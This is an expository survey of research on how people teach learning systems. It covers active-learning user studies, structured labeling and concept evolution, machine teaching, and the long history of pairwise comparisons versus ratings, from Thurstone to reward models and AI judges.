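In their 2014 review, Amershi and colleagues describe this experiment under the heading "Users Are People, Not Oracles". They write that people found the constant questions unbalanced and annoying, that some lost track of what they were teaching, and that people preferred the conditional and on-request modes to constant questions or none at all.

People did make such complaints, but they enjoyed all three questioning modes more than the silent one. Cakmak and colleagues single out only the advantage of the on-request mode as significant. People also thought Simon more intelligent when it asked questions. They preferred a learner that asks to one that keeps quiet, although the heading and the complaints alone might suggest the opposite. Cakmak was an author of both papers, so the change in emphasis did not come from an outsider misreading the experiment.

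*Simultaneous Learning and Covering with Adversarial Noise* (Guillory and Bilmes, 2011) only partly supports the review's claim that it reported similar findings for film recommendations. Guillory and Bilmes built three websites that asked people what they wanted to watch, with questions such as whether they wanted a comedy, and then recommended titles from about 11,000 on Netflix. The simplest site ruled out a title after one answer against it. The second allowed for mistakes by waiting for two such answers. The third also allowed for mistakes, but treated related genres more leniently and began recommending titles earlier.

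They received 59 survey responses, with ratings from 1 to 5:

| | Simplest site | Two answers needed | Related genres considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for finding something to watch | 3.86 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Questions were easy to answer | 4.14 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Right number of questions | 3.44 | 2.83 | 2.90 |

Several people said that the site that needed two answers asked too many questions, and one found them repetitive. A learner that allows for mistakes has to ask some extra questions. If every answer is correct, 14 yes-or-no questions can pick out one title from 11,000, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. If one answer may be wrong, the learner needs at least 18, because the mistake could be in any of the answers. Users preferred the site that treated them as oracles, perhaps because it asked less of them.

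### Answers that need more than yes or no

Several users of the film sites wanted to answer "Maybe". This is a problem for an algorithm that compares questions by their least helpful answers and asks the one whose least helpful answer gives the most information. If "Maybe" is always possible and rules nothing out, every question could yield no information, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing. Guillory and Bilmes suggest that a system designed to tolerate wrong answers could treat "Maybe" as one of them.

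*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compared three kinds of question. A label query asks whether an action was right, a demonstration query asks the teacher to demonstrate an action, and a feature query asks whether some aspect of the task matters. First, 12 people learned four tasks from videos and asked the experimenter an average of about 41 questions each. Then 18 people taught the robot Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink, and answered two questions of each kind.

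| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Simon asked, for example | Whether it could pour cereal in a certain way | To be shown how to add salt from a certain position | Whether the bottle had to start at a certain angle |
| Share of the questions people asked | 14% | 4% | 82% |
| People who ranked it smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| People who ranked it easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
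| Average time to answer | 3.3 s | 24.1 s | 7.2 s |

People's preference for feature queries as the smartest questions was significant, but the differences in ease were not. Because Simon always used the same kind of question for the same task, people may have been judging the task as well as the question. Still, the large share of feature queries in the first experiment fits the earlier finding that people want to tell an email classifier both which folder is right and which words matter.

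Feature queries were harder to understand. Some people needed the experimenter to repeat one. Excluding those cases, the average time to answer falls to 4.1 seconds. Feature queries were also harder to answer with a plain yes or no. One person said "it depended" about pouring from different heights. Another had approved Simon's way of pouring cereal, but explained in the survey that it would work only with a full box. An honest answer like this can mislead the learner, which will apply it to half-empty boxes too. Some people had left out such details because they did not expect Simon to understand them.

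People may also answer wrongly because they cannot see enough of what they are labelling. In *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, Rosenthal and Dey (2010) varied what a system displayed with its questions. In one study, people labelled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. In the other, they sorted strangers' emails into folders and judged whether strangers at work could be interrupted. According to Amershi and colleagues, people in both studies labelled most accurately when the system showed them enough context and its prediction, but not its uncertainty.

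Showing teachers the learner's prediction could have a drawback in active learning. The learner asks about the items on which its predictions are least reliable, so a teacher who accepts the prediction may confirm an error instead of correcting it.

### Letting the teacher go first

Simon's lessons suggest a division of labour in which the teacher provides a few informative examples and the learner asks for whatever is missing. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, worked out how many labels this could take. Let TD be the teaching dimension, the smallest number of well-chosen examples that is always enough, and AL the number of queries that active learning needs in the worst case. In their procedure, the teacher may choose up to TD examples, and then the learner takes over with active learning. The total is never more than

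TD + AL ≤ 2AL

The inequality holds because TD can never be larger than AL. When active learning finishes, its queries and their answers identify the right rule closely enough to form a teaching set, and TD is the size of the smallest teaching set. The teacher's opening examples cannot mislead the learner, provided their labels are correct, because a correct label never rules out the true rule. At best the examples are a perfect teaching set and the learner has nothing left to ask, and at worst active learning starts from the beginning after TD wasted labels.

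Suh and colleagues tested the procedure online with 481 people, who taught an imaginary robot which car prices they would accept. In one task, any price up to $19,000 was acceptable, which can be taught with two examples, $19,000 as acceptable and $19,001 as unacceptable. In the other task, prices from $1,260 to $1,360 were acceptable, which takes four examples, two at each end of the range.

The range is much harder for a learner to find by itself. It starts with only the fact that the acceptable prices lie between $500 and $1,500, so it tries the middle, then the quarters, then the eighths, and so on. Its queries at $1,250 and $1,375 fall just outside the range, and it takes 14 queries to reach an acceptable price, at about $1,312. Finding the two ends takes another six queries each, for a total of 26. A teacher who starts with any acceptable price spares the learner the first 14 queries.

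| | Price limit | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest examples that are enough (TD) | 2 | 4 |
| Labels when the learner chose every item (AL) | 14 | 26 |
| Most labels possible when the teacher went first | 16 | 30 |
| Average labels when the teacher went first | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| People who stopped too early when teaching alone | 15 of 38 | 22 of 37 |

The results are for people who had no instruction in how to teach. Letting the teacher go first took about half as many labels as active learning, and the learner's questions covered what people missed when they taught alone. Some people had misunderstood what the robot needed. One added a price from the middle of the range to examples that were already sufficient. In other groups, more people taught perfectly when they were given worked examples, and still more did when they were given a step-by-step explanation.

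The bound covers only the number of labels, not the effort of giving them. In the range task, people labelled 17.3 prices a minute when the learner chose the prices, but only 2.8 when they had to think of prices themselves. A session took about a minute on average in both cases. A procedure that halves the number of labels may therefore save much less than half of the teacher's time.

The bound also assumes that every label is correct, and Suh and colleagues excluded the 59 people who gave a wrong one. Across the whole experiment, people mislabeled 4 percent of the items the learner asked about and 2.2 percent of the items they chose themselves. Suh and colleagues suspect that people pay less attention to items they did not choose. If mistakes were independent, only about 35 percent of people would answer 26 queries without one at the 4 percent rate. The experiment had twelve conditions with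 about 40 people in each, but only 20 remained in the one where the learner asked all 26 questions about the price range.

A single mistake can ruin this kind of search. The learner's first question about the price limit would be whether $20,000 is acceptable. If someone with a limit of $19,000 says yes, the learner looks only at higher prices from then on and never finds the limit. Some people realised they had accidentally given a wrong answer, and Suh and colleagues recommend letting teachers see and correct their earlier answers.

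## 2014 to 2017: labelers who change their minds, and machine teaching

The teachers in the car-price experiment knew the exact limit they had to teach, so a wrong answer could only be a slip. People who label items for their own purposes often start with a vaguer idea. Suppose a man is labelling web pages to train a classifier that finds pages about cooking. He accepts twenty recipes and then a restaurant review, because the review describes food. Several reviews later, he decides that people looking for cooking pages don't want restaurant reviews, and he starts rejecting them. He has paid attention throughout, but the classifier has now received opposite labels for the same kind of page.

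In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) use the term "concept evolution" for a change in a person's idea of a class while they label examples of it. It differs from the older notion of concept drift, in which the world changes, as when senders of junk mail adopt new tricks.

### The same 200 pages, four weeks later

To find out how common this is, Kulesza and colleagues had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. Amershi (2016) reports in the talk slides *Better Machine Learning Through Data* that the experts gave 81.7 percent of the pages the same label both times, on average. They therefore changed their labels on an average of about 37 pages each. The standard deviation was 6.8 percentage points, so most of the experts probably repeated their labels on between about 75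 and 88 percent of the pages.

Carelessness could explain a figure like this. Suppose each expert had a fixed idea of the class but mislabelled a proportion e of the pages in each session, at random and independently. With two possible labels, the labels from the two sessions agree if both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.817

This gives an e of about 0.10, or 20 slips in each session. But other explanations fit the same figure. Experts who slipped on only 5 percent of the pages would agree with themselves 90.5 percent of the time. If they also changed their minds about 11 percent of the pages, their agreement would fall to about 81.7 percent.

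The direction of the changes helps to separate slips from changes of mind. If people slip in the same way in both sessions, about as many pages should change from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". Someone who has decided to exclude restaurant reviews will mostly change pages from "yes" to "no". A test of symmetry checks for this imbalance. For a person with 37 changed pages, the imbalance would be significant at the 0.05 level if at least 25 changed in the same direction.

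This test found significant changes in the labels of six of the nine experts, whereas chance alone would produce such a result for about one person in twenty. Most of the experts therefore labelled in a systematically different way the second time. Concept evolution is the most likely reason, although taking less care in the second session could also produce lopsided changes. The other three experts may have changed their minds too, because the test can miss a change that adds as many pages to the class as it removes.

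### Why more labels do not settle it

A common remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several for each item and take the majority. This works well against random mistakes. If each label has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three labels is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time, and the majority of five 0.9 percent.

Now suppose that the man with the cooking pages never labels a page by mistake, but 36 of his 200 pages are restaurant reviews, which he accepts at first and later decides to reject. If he labels every page once before changing his mind and once after, his two sets of labels agree on 82 percent of the pages, almost the same figure as for the experts. If he labels every page twice before the change and once after, a majority vote accepts all 36 reviews, although he no longer wants any of them. More labels from before the change would only make the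 outdated answer look more certain. Averaging the labels would give each review a score of two thirds, which would make it look as if he found it borderline, when he was sure each time.

Concept evolution also makes a classifier harder to test. A classifier that perfectly reproduced an average expert's first set of labels would score only 81.7 percent against the second set, and the score alone would not show whether the disagreement came from the classifier's errors or the expert's inconsistency.

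### Groups that can move

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labeling, lets people record a distinction before they decide what to do about it. An ordinary tool for labeling pages about cats offers two piles, "cat" and "not cat". With structured labeling, the labeler can divide each pile into named groups. In Amershi's example, there are groups for cat posters, lions and blogs, as well as for pages that clearly belong in one pile or the other. The labeler can keep a doubtful page in its own group until they have seen more like it. If they later decide that lions don't count as cats, moving the lion group changes the label of every page in it.

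The labeler can also split and merge groups, and use the names to recall earlier decisions. A second version of the tool also recommends groups for new items and shows similar items.

Kulesza and colleagues ran five experiments on concept evolution and structured labeling, including a controlled laboratory study. According to Amershi, people revised their labels more and labeled more consistently with structured labeling, and they preferred it to the traditional method. The statistical tests in her slides all have p-values below 0.04.

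The gain in consistency matters more than the number of revisions, which could have risen simply because the tool made revising easy. Consistent labels can still reflect a poorly chosen concept, but when the labeler is also the end user, nobody else can say which concept is right. Sorting pages into named groups takes more effort than clicking "yes" or "no", and someone whose idea of the class is clear from the start would gain little from the grouping.

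CueFlik's users could also undo their labels, but they often did so in response to the model's behavior. Structured labeling encourages people to revise labels because they have reconsidered the items themselves, so the revised labels should be more useful for training a different model. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* (2018) extends this approach to analysts who begin with only a loose idea of their categories, such as social scientists sorting social media messages.

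### Letting a crowd find the hard cases

Large data sets usually need annotators, who have to apply someone else's concept. *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a company might build a classifier. The person who wants it writes guidelines and sends out perhaps 50,000 examples for labelling. After reading the labels, this person may find that the guidelines were wrong and have to start again. A full round, including training and testing the classifier, typically takes weeks.

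Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argue in *Revolt* that writing complete guidelines is often too much work, even for concepts that seem simple. When the guidelines leave something out, annotators interpret the concept in different ways. Companies often screen annotators or look for poor work to improve labels, but this does not help when careful people have understood the task differently, and it can cause honest work to be rejected.

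Revolt, their system for labelling by groups of online workers, does not use detailed guidelines. Workers label the items according to their own understanding. If they disagree about an item, they explain their labels, and workers then use the explanations to sort the disputed items into groups. The person who commissioned the labels decides afterwards which class each group belongs to. Revolt uses the disagreements, which a majority vote would have hidden, to find where that person still has to decide what the concept covers.

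Suppose the workers disagree about 200 of 1,000 pages and sort those 200 into 20 groups. The project owner then makes 20 decisions instead of 200. If one group contains restaurant reviews, the owner can include them for one classifier and exclude them for another without paying for new labels.

In experiments, Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines, but at a higher initial cost than traditional crowdsourced labelling. Chang and colleagues argue that reusing the groups makes up for some of this cost. That depends on whether the owner ever needs a different definition. Workers who collaborated also produced more accurate labels at lower cost than workers using a version of Revolt without collaboration.

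Disagreement among workers is an imperfect guide to what the owner needs to decide. If 70 percent of workers would count any given restaurant review as cooking, three workers voting independently would all agree on about 37 percent of the reviews (0.7³ + 0.3³). Those reviews would look uncontroversial, and most would be labeled as cooking. An owner who wanted to exclude all restaurant reviews would have to find these some other way.

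### What machine teaching asks of a teacher

Simard and ten colleagues at Microsoft wanted to rebuild the whole process around the teacher. They hoped to raise the number of people who can build models from the tens of thousands of machine-learning experts to the tens of millions who know a subject well. They define machine learning research as work that improves the learning algorithm, and machine teaching research as work that makes the teacher more productive. Learning theorists use "machine teaching" more narrowly, for the design of optimal training sets.

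They ask these people for much more than labels. Someone teaching a classifier to find recipes also chooses where to look for examples, and might search for "source of proteins" and find recipes that use insects. A random sample would rarely contain any, and active learning might not find them either, since a classifier can be wrong with high confidence about a kind of page it has never seen.

The teacher also suggests features, such as whether a page contains the word "recipe", and states how classes are related, for example that every page about tennis is also about sport. Simard and colleagues think the most valuable thing a teacher can do is break a complicated concept into simpler ones. In their example, a teacher labels pages about botanical gardens as gardening, then decides that they don't belong. Normally the teacher would have to relabel every such page. But if a separate classifier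 for botanical gardens supplies a feature to the gardening classifier, the teacher only has to change how the two concepts are related, no matter how many pages there are.

Breaking up a concept can also help a simple model learn something it otherwise could not. Suppose a classifier has to recognise criticism in restaurant reviews. Feature A is 1 if a sentence contains "not", and feature B is 1 if it contains "unpleasant" instead of "pleasant". "Not pleasant" and "unpleasant" are criticisms, but "pleasant" and "not unpleasant" aren't.

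A classifier that gives each feature a weight, adds the weights of those present and compares the total with a threshold cannot learn this. "Pleasant" has neither feature and a total of zero, so the threshold has to be above zero. If A alone and B alone each exceed the threshold, the two together exceed it by even more, and "not unpleasant" becomes a criticism. The teacher can solve the problem by adding a feature that is 1 only when both A and B are present:

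total = A + B − 2 × (A and B)

The total is now 1 for both criticisms and 0 for the other two phrases, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them.

The teacher repeatedly looks for an item that the classifier gets wrong, adds it to the training set with the right label, and retrains the classifier. If the classifier still gets the item wrong, either one of the labels is mistaken or the classifier lacks a feature that would tell the items apart, so the teacher corrects the label or adds the feature. Teachers can also mark an item "undecided", which lets them postpone a decision while their concept is still changing.

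### The analogy with programming

Simard and colleagues compare machine teaching to programming. The teacher's labels, features and statements about how classes are related correspond to source code, and the learning algorithm corresponds to the compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run. Most programmers never need to know how their compiler works, and Simard and colleagues think teachers shouldn't need to know how the learning algorithm works either. They accept that an expert who tuned the algorithm by hand would get better performance.

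Programmers also keep a record of every change to their code, so that they can return to an earlier version or find out who changed what. Simard and colleagues want the same for models. At an internal Microsoft conference in 2016, a panel host asked the audience about their worst nightmare in building models. A woman who worked on Bing described having a good model that nobody could reproduce because the data or the person responsible had disappeared. She said she had seen this "hundreds of times".

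Simard and colleagues also use the analogy to argue that teaching can be predictable work. They asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write the game Tetris, and all said yes. Asked whether they could do it in a month, the engineers gave answers ranging from "I think so" to wondering why it would take more than two days. Machine-learning experts were much less sure that they could teach a computer to recognise kitchen utensils in pictures as well as they could themselves. Simard and colleagues attribute the engineers' confidence to their habit of dividing a problem into parts, such as moving the pieces and keeping score, and believe that teachers could learn to do the same.

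Another difference between the two tasks may explain the answers. Tetris has exact rules that an engineer can check a program against, but nobody has exact rules for what looks like a kitchen utensil. Simard and colleagues write that teachers do not know the "programs" in their own heads, and would not need machine learning if they did. A teacher who is still deciding what counts as cooking may not know how to divide up the concept. The utensils are also an odd example, because Simard and colleagues list computer vision among the fields where labels are so plentiful that a powerful learning algorithm may be a better solution than machine teaching.

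### How good the evidence was

Simard and colleagues support their programme mainly with arguments and anecdotes. They say that Microsoft had successfully applied some of the programme's principles in LUIS, a service for building models that interpret users' requests, and in Bing Local, which used the group's tools to extract information from web pages. These examples show that people could use the principles, but Simard and colleagues do not compare the results with those of teams working in the usual way.

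There is better evidence for some of the tools. In her 2016 slides, Amershi describes an experiment with Feature Insight, a program that helps people think of features by comparing examples in a class with examples outside it. The experiment tested whether people did better with visual summaries than with raw data, and with sets of examples than with single ones. With the summaries, people came up with features that produced better classifiers (p < 0.01), and they preferred the summaries to the raw data. Sets of examples helped only when combined with the summaries. Amershi also reports that people judged a classifier's performance faster and more accurately with ModelTracker, which gives direct access to individual examples, than with the usual table of right and wrong predictions.

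These results support the view, suggested by the CueFlik studies, that better tools make better teachers, but they do not establish that teachers should design features. Simard and colleagues claim that features chosen by a person are immune to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training examples, because the person does not rely on those examples to choose them. But in their teaching loop, people add features because the classifier got a training example wrong. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* found that such changes do not reliably improve a text classifier.

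*A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching* (Taneja, Sikka and Goel, 2022) describes a system that combines a teaching interface with a store of background knowledge. In preliminary experiments on classifying text, they found that such systems could reduce both the time people spent teaching and the classifier's error rate.

Simard and colleagues expected machine teaching to coexist with large models that learn from huge numbers of examples, and thought the two could be combined. Large language models have since removed the need for hand-made features in many of the tasks they had in mind, such as sending customers' comments to the right department. The owner of such a system still has to decide what belongs in each category. After 2023, researchers who studied people evaluating language models again found that they changed their criteria as they read.

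## From 1927 onward: asking people to compare instead of rate

The man labelling cooking pages kept changing his labels because he had not decided which pages counted as cooking. He could have put off that decision if someone had asked him which of two pages was more about cooking. That question asks for a pairwise comparison, whereas an absolute rating scores one item on a fixed scale, such as one to five stars. Psychologists used comparisons to measure opinions long before anyone used comparisons to train a model. In human-computer interaction, *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015) argued for replacing rating questionnaires with ones that ask people to rank two or more options.

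### Measuring with inconsistent answers

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who compares the same two samples on different days may choose differently. Thurstone supposed that the apparent excellence of each sample fluctuates around a typical value, and that people choose whichever sample seems better at that moment. If two samples are close in excellence, the weaker one will often win. If they are far apart, it rarely will. The proportion of wins therefore shows how far apart they are:

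S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of the fluctuations, and r is the correlation between them. The normal curve converts the proportion of wins into x₁₂, which is 0 if the first sample wins half the time and about 1 if it wins 84 percent of the time. In the simplest case, the fluctuations are independent and both have size 1, so the square root is 1.41. A sample that wins 76 percent of the time then has an x₁₂ of 0.71, so it is 1 unit better.

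Thurstone notes that a judge in a generous mood will see more excellence than usual in both samples, which makes the correlation r positive. With an r of 0.5, a sample that is better by the same gap of 1 unit wins 84 percent of the time, because the shared part of the fluctuation cancels out. Contrast lowers r, because a very fine sample can make the one beside it look worse. Thurstone thought the effect of contrast was slight for complex items such as handwriting.

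In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later wrote that perhaps the law's main characteristic is that it doesn't depend on physical measurement. Its unit is subjective, but researchers can still check the results for consistency. If A is 0.5 units better than B, and B is 0.8 units better than C, people should choose A over C about as often as the law predicts for a gap of 1.3 units.

### Recovering scores from wins

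In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that does much the same job with a simpler formula. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. If items i and j have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, then

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent.

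In practice, researchers know who won and have to work out the scores. Suppose people compare three answers to a question, with ten comparisons for each pair:

| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 3 |
| B and C | 7 | 3 |
| A and C | 8 | 2 |

A has 15 wins out of 20, B has 10 and C has 5. The best-fitting scores are the ones that predict exactly these totals. Only the gaps matter, so B's score can be 0. A is then as far above B as C is below it, because their records mirror each other. If A's score is x and C's is −x, A's expected number of wins is

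10 / (1 + e^−x) + 10 / (1 + e^−2x) = 15

The left side is 14.7 when x is 0.7 and 15.2 when x is 0.8. The solution is about 0.76, so the scores are 0.76, 0 and −0.76. These scores don't reproduce every result exactly. The two 7–3 results alone would put A and C 1.69 apart, and the 8–2 result alone would put them 1.39 apart. The fitted scores put them about 1.5 apart.

Reward models in RLHF usually use the same formula, but a neural network calculates each score from the text of the answer. The formula came to RLHF from psychology and statistics, so its use isn't evidence that RLHF borrowed from interactive machine learning.

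### Why ratings drift

Two people can agree about every item and still give different ratings. One may use the whole scale from 1 to 5, while the other rarely gives a 1 or a 5. Researchers often correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by that person's standard deviation. The results, called z-scores, are comparable between people only if they rated items of similar quality. If someone happened to receive only bad essays, their z-scores would make those essays look average.

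A person's ratings also depend on the other items they have seen. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that a rating is a compromise between an item's position in the range of items and its rank among them. Suppose an essay lies halfway between the worst and the best in a batch and is better than 90 percent of the others. If range and rank count equally, its rating would be 70 percent of the way up the scale, or 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a batch where the same essay is still at the halfway point but better than only 10 percent of the others, it would get 2.2. A comparison avoids much of this problem because the same person judges both items at the same time.

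### What a choice leaves out

Adding 10 to every Bradley–Terry score leaves the predictions unchanged. Three terrible answers can therefore receive the same scores as three excellent ones, and the comparisons don't show whether even the best is good enough to use.

The scores also measure how consistently people prefer an item, not how strongly. If everyone finds A slightly better than B, A wins every time and the best-fitting gap between their scores grows without limit. If 73 percent of people love A and hate B, while the rest mildly prefer B, the gap is only 1.

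Comparisons can also take more work, since 15 items make 105 pairs and 100 items make 4,950. Most methods for reducing the number of pairs people must compare assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

### Search results

In *Here or There* (2008), Carterette, Bennett and colleagues had six Microsoft employees judge web pages for 51 search queries. For some queries, the employees rated pages on a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect". For others, they chose the better of two pages, and sometimes could say they "definitely" preferred one. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject a page as bad.

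When one person preferred a page, another agreed about 76 percent of the time. The preferences implied by the five-point ratings agreed only about 66 percent of the time, but that figure depends on how ties are treated. Carterette and colleagues broke ties at random, as if people had no idea which of two "Good" pages was better. They calculated that direct comparisons would keep a significant advantage if people agreed on up to about 70 percent of the tied pairs, and that above 80 percent the ratings would do better.

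People took a median of 2.9 seconds to choose between two pages and 6.3 seconds to rate one. Familiarity explains part of the difference, because the same page appeared in several comparisons, but choices were still faster than ratings when a page appeared for the first time (3.9 seconds). Comparing can still take longer overall, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of pages. At these speeds, rating 15 pages takes about a minute and a half, and comparing all 105 pairs takes five minutes.

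People's preferences were transitive in over 99 percent of cases, so a sorting procedure could skip most of the pairs. Dropping bad pages as well reduced the number of judgements for 15 pages to about 40, which would take just under two minutes. A blog post on the study, *Pairwise comparisons for relevance evaluation*, objects that with enough items, ratings must eventually become more efficient. Sorting only delays this, since the number of comparisons still grows faster than the number of items.

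The "definitely" option was unreliable. When one person definitely preferred a page, another person definitely preferred the same page only 13 to 25 percent of the time, although they usually agreed about which page was better.

### Films and photographs

Nicolas Jones and colleagues tested whether people's preferences stay the same over time. In several studies, more than 200 people rated or compared films and television series. *Comparisons Instead of Ratings* (Jones, Brun and Boyer, 2011) reports that comparisons were almost 20 percent more stable than ratings, and their *Initial Perspectives From Preferences Expressed Through Comparisons* (2011) gives the interval as fifteen days. However, a rating can change in more ways than a choice can. Someone who lowers a film from five stars to four may still prefer it to all the same films as before.

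Ratings and comparisons mostly agreed on the order of the films. When people preferred one film to another in a comparison, their ratings matched in 92.5 percent of cases. When they called two films equal, they had given them equal ratings only 42.7 percent of the time. People found comparisons easier but felt that ratings gave them more control. Within three minutes, some had sorted the films into three levels and others into as many as nine, which suggests that no single rating scale would suit everyone. In one of the experiments, fewer than half the participants contradicted themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or with a similar loop. Most of these loops included a pair they had called equal.

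*Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012) tested two kinds of rating and two kinds of comparison on small differences in image quality. It used ten photographs, each with three levels of compression and three levels of sharpening. Seventeen people did the rating tasks and eleven did the comparisons, and everyone repeated their tasks on three different days.

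| Method | Judgements needed, light or medium compression | Judgements needed, medium or heavy compression | Photographs judged in 30 minutes, six versions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one image | 38 | 66 | 32 |
| Rate an image and the original | 27 | 36 | 17 |
| Choose the better image | 26 | 29 | 63 |
| Choose and mark the size of the difference | 26 | 48 | 40 |

The middle columns show how many judgements a typical photograph would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. All four methods ranked the versions almost identically, but the simple choice was significantly more sensitive than either kind of rating. It was also the fastest when a sorting algorithm selected the pairs. Asking people to mark the size of the difference took longer and had no measurable benefit.

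Some of the advantage may have come from how the images were shown, since people rated a single image from memory after seeing it for three seconds but could look at both images in a comparison for as long as they liked. Mantiuk and colleagues warn that rating single images may work better when the differences between images are larger.

### When comparing beats scoring

Anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether ratings therefore contain at least as much information as comparisons. They used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and randomly assigned each task's 100 participants to give numbers or to choose between two items. They then converted the numbers into choices and counted the errors. For taglines and search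 results, which have no correct answer, they counted how often people disagreed.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
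| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring every time. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by first scoring each one. For example, someone may know that Paris is closer to London than to Moscow without any idea of the distances. However, scoring ten items also orders all 45 possible pairs, while participants who compared items ordered only the pairs they saw.

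Thurstone's law shows how much a direct comparison has to reduce noise to make up for recording only which item seems better. Suppose two items are almost equally good, and a person's impression of each fluctuates with variance σ². If people rate each item n times on separate occasions, the estimated gap in quality has a variance of 2σ²/n. If they compare the items n times, the variance is πσ²(1 − r)/n, where r is the correlation between the two impressions during a comparison. Comparing is therefore more accurate when r is above 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, which requires much of the fluctuation to affect both items equally, as a generous mood does. If the two impressions were independent, r would be zero and rating would be more accurate.

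Comparisons lose this advantage when the gap between two items is large, because one item wins nearly every time and further wins add little information. A gap twice the size of the noise in a comparison takes almost five times as many comparisons to measure as accurately as a gap near zero.

Shah and colleagues proved more generally that, with many items, the error changes with the number of items and the number of judgements in the same way for both formats, so the choice between them depends on how noisy a single judgement is in each. They recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers before collecting the rest of the data.

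### Machine translation returns to ratings

The best-known contest in machine translation, run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), went from ratings to comparisons and back. In its early years, people rated the fluency and accuracy of translations on five-point scales, but their ratings agreed poorly. From 2008 the organisers relied mainly on relative ranking, in which an annotator ranked up to five systems' translations of a sentence from best to worst. A ranking of five translations gave ten pairwise comparisons. In 2016 the organisers tried a new kind of rating, direct assessment, alongside the rankings, and in 2017 they made it the official method.

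Yvette Graham, Timothy Baldwin and colleagues had developed direct assessment over the previous few years. An annotator sees one translation beside a human reference translation and moves a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well the translation expresses the reference's meaning. The organisers convert each person's scores to z-scores and average them for each system. They also include deliberately damaged translations, and exclude annotators who don't reliably score these lower than the originals.

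The organisers had several reasons to switch. Annotators had often disagreed about rankings, and a ranking could not show whether the best system was any good or whether the field had improved since the previous year. The number of ratings needed grows only in proportion to the number of systems. The damaged translations made it practical to use online workers. In the 2016 trial, the two methods put the systems in very similar orders.

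A contest like this can also work with noisy ratings. If individual scores vary by 20 points, the average of 1,500 independent scores varies by only about half a point. Averaging does not help someone who has only one rating of each of two answers and needs to know which is better.

The switch is good evidence that ratings can work well, but it didn't test the format alone, because direct assessment also brought a finer scale, a correction for each annotator and a check on careless work. Averaging ratings also doesn't remove biases that the annotators share. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark individual errors in translations from the contest. Their rankings differed substantially from those based on the online workers' scores, and the professionals showed a clearer preference for human translations.

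### Ratings and comparisons of language-model answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and AI judges score language models' answers from 1 to 7 and also compare the same answers in pairs, choosing the better one. The preferences implied by the scores differed from the direct choices about 60 percent of the time, for both people and AI judges. Ties probably explain part of this, since even random guessing between two options would produce only 50 percent disagreement. Some of the rest was systematic, as people gave higher scores to answers packed with information but paid more attention to accuracy when they compared two answers.

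The format also affected which model seemed better. Evaluators preferred a model trained on comparisons to one trained on ratings when they judged by comparing, but not when they judged by rating. A developer who uses the same format for training and testing may therefore overestimate how much the training helped.

Developers now often use AI models as judges, and some of the same differences between comparing and rating appear there. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI judges assessed six possible replies to each of 300 situations. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.71 when they compared replies and 0.36 when they scored each reply separately. With those correlations, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 1.6 judgements per reply with comparisons and seven with scores. The gain in accuracy was smaller, as comparisons matched the majority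 of human rankings 73 percent of the time and separate scores 63 to 69 percent.

*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) had AI judges predict people's emotional responses to news items. A scale built from five judges' comparisons agreed with the human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did, though some of that gain may come from combining five judges. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) found less benefit from comparison in a small model trained to choose among options. Scoring each option separately remained competitive across five benchmarks, and comparing helped only on some tasks. Showing the model the other options did not ensure that it compared them effectively.

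### Recording the strength of a preference

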